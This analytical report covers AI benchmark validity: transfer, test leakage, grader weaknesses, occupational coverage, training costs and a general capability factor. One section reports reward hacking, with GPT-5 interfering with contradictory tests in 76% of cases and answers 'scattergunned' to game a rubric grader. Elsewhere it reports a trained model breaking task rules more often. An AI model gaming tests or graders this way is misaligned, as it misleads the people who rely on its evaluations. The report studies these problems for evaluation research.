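Surge AI has run larger experiments. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks. They held back 40 more tasks but used them only to check that training had worked. The held-back tasks shared their tools, templates and grading method with the training set, so a model that had learned to exploit any of these would do well on both. They therefore also tested the model on five outside benchmarks, and it improved on all of them. Two involved programming, which the training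 tasks did not cover. On one of those, the share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests on its own code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

Mehta and Chen's model gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer coding benchmark, but lost 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 6.3 points in a harness it had trained with and 1.6 points in a different harness, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

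| Experiment | Gain on new tasks of the same design | Gain on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 14.9 to 78.6 | −3.2 to 6.7, averaged over four environments |
| Mehta and colleagues | 17.5 | 2.8 to 9.6 |
| Mehta and Chen, programming data | 2.4 or 8.6, depending on the reasoning setting | −0.5 to 6.3 |

These tests differ in difficulty, so the columns are only roughly comparable, and 17.5 points on 40 tasks is a rise from 4 passes to 11. Still, transfer in the Surge experiments looks real but partial. It can also be uneven within a single test. Mehta and Chen trained another copy of the model on questions about PDF documents, and its pass rate on AutomationBench rose by 8.0 points, although it had not been trained on that kind of business software. It got better at finding the data it needed, but it also broke at least one of a task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%,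 and an employer might well care more about the broken rules.

### Remembered answers on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has a serious leakage problem, because its bugs and their fixes come from popular public code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 prompted three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

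Remembering a task helps a model especially when the task's tests are flawed. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name or an option that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, its written reasoning mentioned an option introduced in a later version of the software, and the hidden tests required that option. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

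A later study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), gave models only a task's identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, with no access to the code. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and could recall parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

This doesn't mean that 65% of a model's score comes from memory, because a model that remembers which file to change might have found that file anyway. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53% of the time on other code. Much of the apparent memory may therefore be good guessing or general familiarity with public code. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many points leakage adds to current scores.

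Developers can limit how much memorisation inflates their reported scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench test sets for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas* also compared models' successful answers on its own, newer benchmark with the human solutions and found no sign of word-for-word copying.

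A benchmark with less leakage can still produce misleading scores. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because it found less memorisation there. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to that score, so at least roughly 10 points must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and others can be solved only by guessing or remembering a requirement that the task description leaves out.

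### Satisfying the grader

Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a hacked pass looks like an honest one. Zhong and colleagues got around this in 2025 by writing coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. Reiter reports in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, the highest rate of any model Zhong's team tested. This shows that a capable model may interfere with the tests when it can't satisfy them properly, but the rate is not an estimate of how often models cheat on normal tasks, where an honest solution exists.

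Graders outside programming have weaknesses too. In September 2026, Mercor (2026) replaced the model that grades APEX-Agents because the old one mishandled "scattergunned" answers, which list several possibilities without committing to one, to raise the chance that something matches the rubric. The new grader gives no credit for criteria met this way.

The change of grader matters for the earlier training results because GLM-4.7's final answers were about three times as long after training as before. Foody and colleagues argued in February that the model was not scattergunning, since the increase was moderate and the untrained model had often replied only that it couldn't find the files. They may be right, but regrading the old answers with the new grader would show how much of the gain, if any, came from hedging.

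Developers can also remove the incentive during training. In Mehta and Chen's chart tasks, an answer that gave two alternative values scored zero.

### What Goodhart's law predicts

People usually quote Goodhart's law, which Cai invoked against data vendors, as a warning about measures that become targets. That wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, though Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) attributes it to the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart claimed that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something.

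Goodhart's version is more useful here because it is about the relationship between two things, in this case benchmark scores and real work. If it holds, a ten-point rise will tend to come with a smaller improvement in real work once developers aim at the score, though models may still improve and the score may still be useful.

Goodhart's law applies most directly to design-specific skill and reward hacking, since both become worth pursuing when someone wants a higher score for its own sake. Transferable skill keeps the relationship between benchmark scores and real work intact. Leakage damages that relationship even when nobody is targeting SWE-bench, because public code gets into training data anyway. Goodhart's law covers leakage only when a developer trains on test items, or leaves them in the data, because they want a high score.

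Heiner illustrates, without measurements, how a benchmark score and people's opinion of a model might diverge. At first, optimising for the benchmark improves both. Then the score keeps rising while people's opinion levels off and eventually falls. Liu and colleagues report preliminary results with a similar pattern, but they compare one simulated environment with others, not a benchmark with real work.

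### Why private tests solve only part of the problem

The usual remedy is to keep test questions secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, separate a benchmark's content from its design. The content consists of the questions, answer keys and scoring rules. The design specifies the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and gives evidence that scores reflect it. They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public.

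Keeping test questions private is a good defence against leakage. Truong and colleagues cite an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. But to test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company that runs it, which could record them. Truong and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to replace questions regularly.

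But keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. Their model for a good benchmark is the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications. Anyone can write practice questions to those specifications, just as Toloka writes tasks in the format of Terminal-Bench Science.

In the January experiment, GLM 4.6 nearly doubled its score on APEX-Agents without training on any of the benchmark's 480 tasks, so keeping the tasks private would not have changed the result. Mercor's own pages are inconsistent about how much of the benchmark is private. The September training guide describes all 480 tasks as public, while Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the full set as private, so that nobody can train on it.

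New questions don't prevent hill-climbing either. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise, because users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest.

Private tests also require more trust in whoever runs them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because it could read them. Truong and colleagues are particularly concerned about Scale AI, which ran private tests while also supplying training data to developers. They argue that similar patterns in the tests and the training data could give Scale AI's customers an artificial advantage, though they do not measure any such advantage.

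Economic theory offers a partial answer. Truong and colleagues discuss a model by Ederer and colleagues in which an employer rewards several kinds of performance but hides how much each will count. Under some conditions, this leads workers to spread their effort instead of concentrating on one measure. A benchmark's owner could similarly announce that it will test a skill such as contract review, but prepare several quite different formats and not reveal which will count. A developer could still train for every format it could think of, but that would be more expensive than copying one and would bring the training closer to contract review itself.

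## How much paid work benchmarks cover, and whether training could cover the rest

A benchmark measures only the work it contains, whether or not anyone has trained for it. In 2026, two teams compared well-known benchmarks with the paid work Americans do. One found that the benchmarks covered more than half of broad job families, and the other found that they covered about 5% of individual tasks. The missing work matters because developers who train mainly for benchmarks give their models no direct practice at it.

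### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

Both teams used O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. It lists each occupation's tasks and groups occupations into job families, such as sales or legal work. Lawyers have 22 tasks, including drafting and reviewing legal documents, analysing the probable outcomes of cases and supervising legal assistants. O\*NET also sorts tasks by type of activity at three levels, with 2,087 detailed work activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 broad ones, such as getting information (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026, *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*).

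Suppose a benchmark task is to find the clauses in a lease that let the landlord raise the rent. A researcher gives a language model the task's instruction and O\*NET's list of work tasks, and the model picks the entries that fit. It would probably pick the lawyers' task of reviewing legal documents, and perhaps one of the property managers' tasks too.

Some tasks are hard to assign to one kind of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or computing. People who checked a sample of 90 of the language model's matches agreed with about 90% of them.

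### A concentration in computing

Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. In each benchmark, a model acts in an interactive setting such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble real work. For the larger benchmarks, the team sampled tasks until new ones added little variety.

Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which by the team's estimate accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management had only 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of managers' work is digital, and legal work had 0.3%, although it is 70% digital. Differences in total pay don't explain this. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, US employers pay computing and mathematical staff $563.6 billion a year, office and administrative staff $869.8 billion, and managers $1,326.3 billion.

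The benchmarks also concentrate on a few activities. Getting information and working with computers dominate the benchmarks, but they account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each activity is weighted by its importance in each job. Benchmark tasks rarely involve dealing with other people, even though most jobs require it.

Wang and colleagues think benchmark-makers have favoured fields where it is easy to write instructions and check results. They also partly defend the emphasis on programming, on the grounds that people use software for tasks in many other fields, so a model that programs well may speed up work there too.

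Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of job families and 85.4% of the 41 broad activities. Activities are easier to cover because a single task can involve several of them, and nearly every task involves getting information. GDPval's 220 public tasks alone cover 47.8% of job families and 58.5% of activities, more than any other benchmark. SWE-bench has ten times as many tasks but covers 13.0% of families and 17.1% of activities.

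### Mercor's map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies much the same method at a finer scale. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that test whether models can do work, rather than answer questions about it, and that the best models have not yet mastered. Each needed at least 25 public tasks, except Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, whose hidden tasks the company can read. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks in each job family, because programming and research would otherwise have dominated the set.

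An O\*NET task counts as covered if the language model matched at least five benchmark prompts to it. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered, and 208 of 923 occupations meet that standard.

Both rules can overstate coverage. Five prompts about leases would count as covering the whole task of drafting and reviewing legal documents, which also includes wills and patent applications. They would also count as covering the occupation of lawyer, even if no benchmark tested any of its other 21 tasks.

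Mercor then combined these results with estimates, also from a language model, of how long people spend on each task. It concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage.

Coverage is highest where total pay is highest. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but those of legal secretaries and court clerks very little, although AI could affect all three jobs about equally.

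Mercor has a commercial interest in this result, because it could sell the benchmarks that its map shows are missing. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion. It also pointed to more than 800 US occupations with work on which nobody has yet tested models. Mercor acknowledges that leaving benchmarks off its list makes coverage look lower than it is, and that it can't say by how much. The academic study also found that benchmarks neglect large parts of the economy, which makes it harder to dismiss the map as marketing.

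### Why one figure is ten times the other

Most of the difference between 56.5% and 5% comes from what the two teams counted.

| Unit | Share covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Broad work activities | 85.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Job families | 56.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Job families with at least one covered task | 16 of 22, or 73% | Mercor |
| Occupations with at least one covered task | 208 of 923, or 23% | Mercor |
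| Working hours | About 10% | Mercor |
| Individual tasks | 924 of 18,797, or 5% | Mercor |

The academic study's 56.5% equals 13 of 23 job families, and its other family percentages are also multiples of one twenty-third. This suggests that the study counted a whole family as covered if any benchmark task fell within it. Mercor's data shows higher coverage than the academic study when coverage is counted by family.

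The lists of benchmarks also differ. Mercor left out tests that the best models have mastered, so it may miss work that models already do well. It also included its own APEX tests, which cover law. That may help explain why its map covers five of the seven legal occupations, while legal work made up only 0.3% of the tasks in the academic study. But even a very small number of tasks can include one or two for most of a field's occupations.

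O\*NET includes jobs such as roofing and cooking, which a test of office software wouldn't be expected to cover. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 O\*NET tasks that involve computer use. If these include all 924 of Mercor's covered tasks, the benchmarks cover about 16% of the computer tasks. These coverage figures don't measure what models can do. Models may be good at work that no public benchmark covers, either because developers trained them on private tasks or because skills carried over from other tasks.

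### Work that is hard to turn into a test

Some work is missing from benchmarks because it is expensive to recreate. A model can't practise handling a company's orders without a copy of the ordering system, filled with believable customers and stock. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to use for training. Models can't always train on the real site either. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents. Somerstep and colleagues found ready-made connections to AI models for at most 33% of the kinds of software listed in O\*NET.

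Other work is easy to set up but hard to grade. Mathematics and programming, which came first in reinforcement learning according to Barber and Denain, both offer answers that a program can check. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 freelance projects that include video, audio and 3D models, and people have to grade the results.

Even with that expense, the same benchmark had to exclude projects that required physical labour, direct contact with the client, or evaluation over a long period. A freelancer who redesigns a shop's website, for example, normally discusses the design with the owner, who may need months to find out whether the new site increases sales. The exclusions left projects from 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. These projects are still substantial, with an average of 28.9 hours of human work each.

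Scripted customers and colleagues can replace some of the missing people. Somerstep and colleagues removed necessary details from workplace requests and had a language model play a user who could supply them. Most often, the model they tested asked for only some of the missing information. It often finished the job anyway, apparently by guessing the rest. A real customer might be less forgiving and might change the request halfway through.

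Private context is another obstacle. Foody says professional work depends on knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company does it. Two insurers may handle the same claim differently because their rules differ on when to call an investigator. A public benchmark can include a rulebook for an invented insurer, but it can't include a real insurer's unwritten habits.

### The case for training on everything

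None of these obstacles is necessarily permanent. An optimist could argue that coverage is low because companies have only recently begun to build such tasks, and that they will keep going until little is left. The argument depends on four premises:

1. People can break valuable work into tasks.
2. Graders can tell good attempts at those tasks from bad ones.
3. Skills learned on some tasks transfer to others, so nobody has to write a task for every situation.
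4. Building the tasks and training on them costs less than the work is worth.

The argument is that if all four are true, developers can close the gap between benchmarks and work by hill-climbing. They would find work that models do badly, build tasks from it, train until the scores rise, and move on to the next kind of work.

Foody (2025) argues in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* that people pay to have tax returns filed millions of times, while someone pays only once to teach a model to file them. He also says reinforcement learning is now so effective that it "can saturate any eval", but he accepts that scores on existing benchmarks don't show whether a return minimized the client's tax or a lesson plan helped students learn.

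Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

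This shows how quickly models can master well-defined work. But the comparison between Claude and the accountants used only four tasks, which Mercor had simplified. It is also little evidence of whether training on accounting tasks caused the improvement. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, well over a year before the study, and Mercor describes the benchmark as recent. General progress, or training on other accounting material, may explain most of the improvement.

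#### Breaking work into tasks

O\*NET shows that a list of tasks can describe almost any job, but doing each task well on its own may not be enough to do the job. For example, one of the 22 tasks O\*NET lists for lawyers is supervising legal assistants, which consists largely of noticing problems while doing other things.

Foody describes a Mercor project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by a leading model that was using a software tool. At first, all of them found some easily. Six months later, only 20 still could. Mercor then gave the model more tools and set tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 people could find mistakes again.

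The model's skill at short tasks clearly hadn't been enough for long ones. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in recorded attempts at benchmarks, with success rates falling sharply as the number of steps rose, even in programming, where models had the most practice. An optimist would say this is how the process should work, because the longer assignments become the next training tasks. The premise is therefore plausible only if "tasks" includes whole projects, which are the most expensive to build and grade.

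#### Grading the attempts

A grader that is good enough for a benchmark may be useless for training, because training requires so many more attempts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* expects an attempt at a leading developer's training task to grow from about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) to about 500,000 within a year. At the paper's assumed price of $15 per million tokens, each attempt would then cost $7.50, and its estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task would cover about 320 attempts.

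If a person needed 15 minutes to grade each attempt, 320 attempts at a single task would take 80 hours to grade. Scale AI can have people grade 240 projects once for each new model, but a developer training on thousands of such projects needs a program or another model to grade them.

For a growing range of work, model graders with good rubrics may be enough for training. A rubric can check, for example, that a tax return applies the relevant deductions. The remaining problem is work whose quality shows only later. Whether a lesson plan works depends on what the students remember next term, and a developer can't wait a term for the result of each attempt. The developer has to train the model on an expert's opinion of the plan instead, so the model learns to write plans that experts like.

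#### Transfer

The training experiments so far show partial transfer, with better results for larger models and more realistic tasks than for small models in simple games. O\*NET's levels help show how much transfer the argument needs. Without any transfer, developers would need separate training material for each of 18,797 tasks. If practice at a detailed activity carried over to every job that involved it, they would need 2,087 sets. If skills carried over across each intermediate activity, they would need 332.

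Nobody has tested whether training a model on an activity in one occupation improves its performance on the same activity in another, though a developer could. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others, so the amount of transfer probably depends heavily on the kind of work.

#### Cost

This rough calculation uses published prices and assumes that each unit of work needs 1,000 training tasks. That number is generous by current standards, since Mercor used fewer than 1,000 for three whole professions in its January experiment, though the model still failed most of the test tasks after training. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and the calculation adds $2,400 for computing.

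| Unit that needs its own 1,000 training tasks | Number of units | Cost at $200 per task | Cost at $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every O\*NET task | 18,797 | $49 billion | $83 billion |
| O\*NET tasks that involve computer use | 5,806 | $15 billion | $26 billion |
| Detailed work activities | 2,087 | $5.4 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Intermediate work activities | 332 | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

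The second row is the most relevant because these prices are for computer work. Its higher figure, $26 billion, is about 3% of what US employers pay office and administrative staff a year. It is also more than developers now spend on training tasks. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments the following year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. But developers could spread the cost over several years, and several of them could buy the same tasks.

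The assumptions could be badly wrong without changing this conclusion. If each unit needed 10,000 tasks, the total would be about $255 billion, still less than a third of one year's pay for office staff. If tasks cost $15,000 each, as in Heiner's hypothetical example of difficult programming work, 5.8 million of them would cost $87 billion before computing costs. If attempts grew another fivefold in length at the same price per token, computing would cost $12,000 per task, or about $70 billion in total.

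Time may be a tighter limit than money. Foody has suggested that a leading developer might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At that rate, 5.8 million tasks would take almost ten years. Several vendors could work at once, but Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. They said finding experts is fairly easy, but it is hard to manage them and check their work, including whether they had a language model write it.

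AI can already write tasks much faster than experts can. Somerstep and colleagues used the model Kimi K2.5 to generate almost 5,000 workplace scenarios for nine occupations from O\*NET's task descriptions. The same model then attempted the scenarios and made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It also simulated the software and the user, so any mistake about a job could appear in both the test and the answers. The scenarios did not require finished documents or slides. Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks contain only simplified fragments of real work.

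Occupations also differ widely in how quickly training would pay for itself. An average occupation has about 20 O\*NET tasks, so creating 1,000 training tasks for each O\*NET task would cost about $88 million at the higher price. If the trained model saved employers 5% of their spending on an occupation's pay, they would recover that cost in about two weeks for an occupation with $50 billion in annual pay. For one with $500 million, it would take three and a half years, by which time many of the training tasks would probably need replacing. This may be one reason why there are benchmarks for lawyers' work but not for court clerks' work.

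Company-specific work is harder still to justify. Foody's comparison with tax returns depends on paying for the training only once, which is possible because tax rules are the same for everyone in a country. An insurer that wanted a model to learn its own way of handling claims might need its own tasks, and 1,000 of them would cost $4.4 million at the same price. That could be worthwhile for a large insurer but not for a small one. Foody's company now offers to build evaluations for individual businesses. It would be cheaper to train models to learn an unfamiliar company's rules from its documents, because that general training would again be a one-time cost. Whether that works depends on how much of the company's practice is written down.

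The cost premise looks sound for common computer work, but weaker for small occupations and individual firms. Grading is a more serious obstacle, especially when results take months to appear. Even if every premise held, reward hacking and skills specific to a benchmark's design could raise scores on a thousand benchmarks without improving the work.

### Choosing what developers aim for

If developers aim for whatever benchmarks reward, how much each part of a benchmark counts matters as well as how much work it covers. Most benchmarks average the results, so every item has the same weight. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses economic theory to work out what the weights should be when a developer will respond to them.

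In their model, a benchmark designer announces the weights, then a developer decides where to spend effort. The developer wants a high score but dislikes the cost of the effort and the risk that it won't raise the score. The designer wants the improvements to be worth as much as possible to society, after subtracting the developer's costs from effort and risk.

The simplest case has one item. Let *w* be the value to society of a one-point improvement and *v* the weight that the designer gives the item. Let *x* be how easily effort improves the result, *s* the random variation in results, and *r* how strongly the developer dislikes risk. The developer will put in enough effort to raise the expected result by *xv*, and the net benefit is

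*wxv* − ½*xv*² − ½*rsv*²

The first term is the value of the improvement, the second the cost of the effort, and the third the cost of the risk. The benefit is greatest when

*v* = *wx* / (*x* + *rs*)

If results had no random variation, the best weight for an item would be *w*, its value to society. Noise reduces that weight, but less so for items that are easy to improve. With *w* = 1 and *x* = 4, the weight is 0.8 if *rs* is 1 and 0.25 if *rs* is 12.

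With many items, the formula becomes *v* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*. Here *v* and *w* are lists with one entry per item, Σ records the noise, and *M* is a table showing how far effort on one item also improves each of the others. The expected results are *Mv*. Work that no benchmark includes has a weight of zero, so a developer who responds only to the score will improve that work only if effort on weighted work also improves it. If the relevant entries in *M* are zero, the uncovered work won't improve at all.

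Haupt and colleagues then estimated value to society, ease of improvement and noise for test items in OLMES, a collection of mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. They based value on a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model linked each test item to O\*NET activities. They estimated ease of improvement by comparing versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. They estimated noise by comparing copies of a 410-million-parameter model whose training differed only in its random starting conditions.

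Only 6% of the weight that test items placed on work activities fell on activities for which workers welcomed both automation and assistance. Every mathematics item did worse than at least one general-knowledge item on the team's measures of value. After allowing for difficulty, the team found that HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, had about three times as much noise as MMLU, a set of exam questions.

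The cheapest way to improve performance also varied by item: imitation of worked examples for 50% of items, reinforcement learning for 35%, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) for 14%. Items that responded best to pretraining cost far more to improve than those that responded best to imitation. A plain average across items may therefore encourage developers to work on whatever is cheapest to improve and neglect the rest.

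These results are far from enough to recommend a benchmark for work. The models are smaller than those that leading developers train, in some cases thousands of times smaller, and larger models may respond differently. The items are short questions, not work assignments. The survey covers the wishes of workers but not those of customers or employers, and a mathematics item may be more valuable than the survey suggests if practising mathematics improves other skills. The authors have not calculated a full set of weights, because they would first have to decide how averse developers are to risk and whether to value automation or assistance.

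The basic model also treats a higher result on an item as a real improvement that has value to society. It has no separate term for effort spent on memorising answers or exploiting a grader.

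## Whether other benchmarks predict scores on work-like tests

Benchmarks don't cover most paid work, so employers often have to judge a model by its scores on tests of something else. This is reasonable only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which they generally do. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different fields (0.68) as between benchmarks in the same field (0.79).

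What an employer can conclude from this depends on why the scores agree.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence, explained this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies Spearman's statistical methods to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

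A general factor combines each test-taker's scores into one number, weighting them to capture as much as possible of what the tests have in common. The simplest version typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 AI models on five benchmarks, it accounted for 90%. Among the models released from September 2024 on, it accounted for 64%, but there were only four of them.

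Several different causes can produce a general factor. Spearman attributed it to a kind of mental energy. A rival theory from 1916 holds that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, so any two tests share some of them. In AI models, a general factor could also arise because the models learn from much the same text and developers optimise them for known benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But if a model's coding score rose, a firm that wants help with bookkeeping could expect that to probably improve too in a deep world,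 while in a contingent world it would improve only if the developer had also worked on bookkeeping.

Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world. The strongest pattern in its data after the general factor separated Claude models from the rest. Claude models did better than their general level on tasks that involve operating software, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. The pattern was only borderline significant. Developers' spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, but they might buy such data in a deep world too, if training on one field helped with others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the matter as open.

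### How a shared trend creates a correlation

Suppose that developers release four models a year, and that skill at coding has nothing to do with skill at reviewing contracts. Each year's models include every combination of strong and weak on the two tests, by the standards of that year. The invented scores below give coding first, then contracts:

| Year | Strong on both | Strong on coding only | Strong on contracts only | Weak on both |
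|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 20 | 20, 40 | 20, 20 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |
| 2026 | 80, 80 | 80, 60 | 60, 80 | 60, 60 |

Within any one year, models' coding scores have zero correlation with their contract scores. Across all twelve models, the correlation is about 0.73 because newer models do better on both tests. Subtracting each year's average from the scores would reduce the correlation to zero.

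So a trend alone could produce a correlation as high as the median Epoch AI found among real benchmarks. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its sources is the time horizon published by the evaluator METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, in human working time. METR's data cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

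The choice of models can reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. In the smaller group, any single index would have been a poor guide to at least one of the tests, since no weighted average of the two could have a correlation above about 0.42 with both (√((1 − 0.64)/2) ≈ 0.42).

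### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch nevertheless publishes a single index. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit more capable should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, which lets it compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

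Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything a model can do, but they use one because it is simple and gives sensible results. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), against a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than predicting the average for every model, although there were few models to test it on. These results have the same weakness as the invented example, because METR's models span several years of progress.

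Combining benchmarks into an index dilutes the effect of training for any one of them. Raising one score out of thirty barely moves the index, but a developer who buys training data for all thirty moves it a great deal. One inflated score can also matter if a model has few scores, and a model needs only four to get a rating. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise models for specific benchmarks "without doing better across the board", and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively.

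The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The faster rise could reflect faster improvement in models generally, or more training on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

### Two tests of the same benchmarks

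In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether work-like benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Its operator, Artificial Analysis, runs every model under the same conditions. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

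Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (tasks done at a command line) and two tests from the tau-bench family (serving simulated customers). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Zhu then used factor analysis, which separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Release date explained about half of the variation between models on that factor (R² = 0.505).

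Zhu had set thresholds for each prediction in advance:

| Prediction | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Supported |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of the three factors | 0.505, the highest | Supported |
| Removing the date trend reduces its share | Drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
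| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A factor stronger than chance, with all four loading mainly on it | No such factor | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero, and gains on most of the four | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods |

The first failure was narrow, with a drop of 14.9 points against a threshold of 15. The interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the result is weak evidence either way. The original plan used one row per base model, which would have given a drop of 24.1 points and a pass. Zhu had also based the threshold on a misreading of an earlier study. Zhu reported both problems and left the verdict as a failure.

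The second failure is more informative. Zhu counted the factors by comparing their strength with that of factors in random data of the same size. On a scale where each of the twelve benchmarks counts as 1, the first factor had a strength of 9.53. The second had a strength of only 0.91, below the 1.57 that a second factor could reach in random data. Only the first factor passed, both before and after Zhu removed the date trend.

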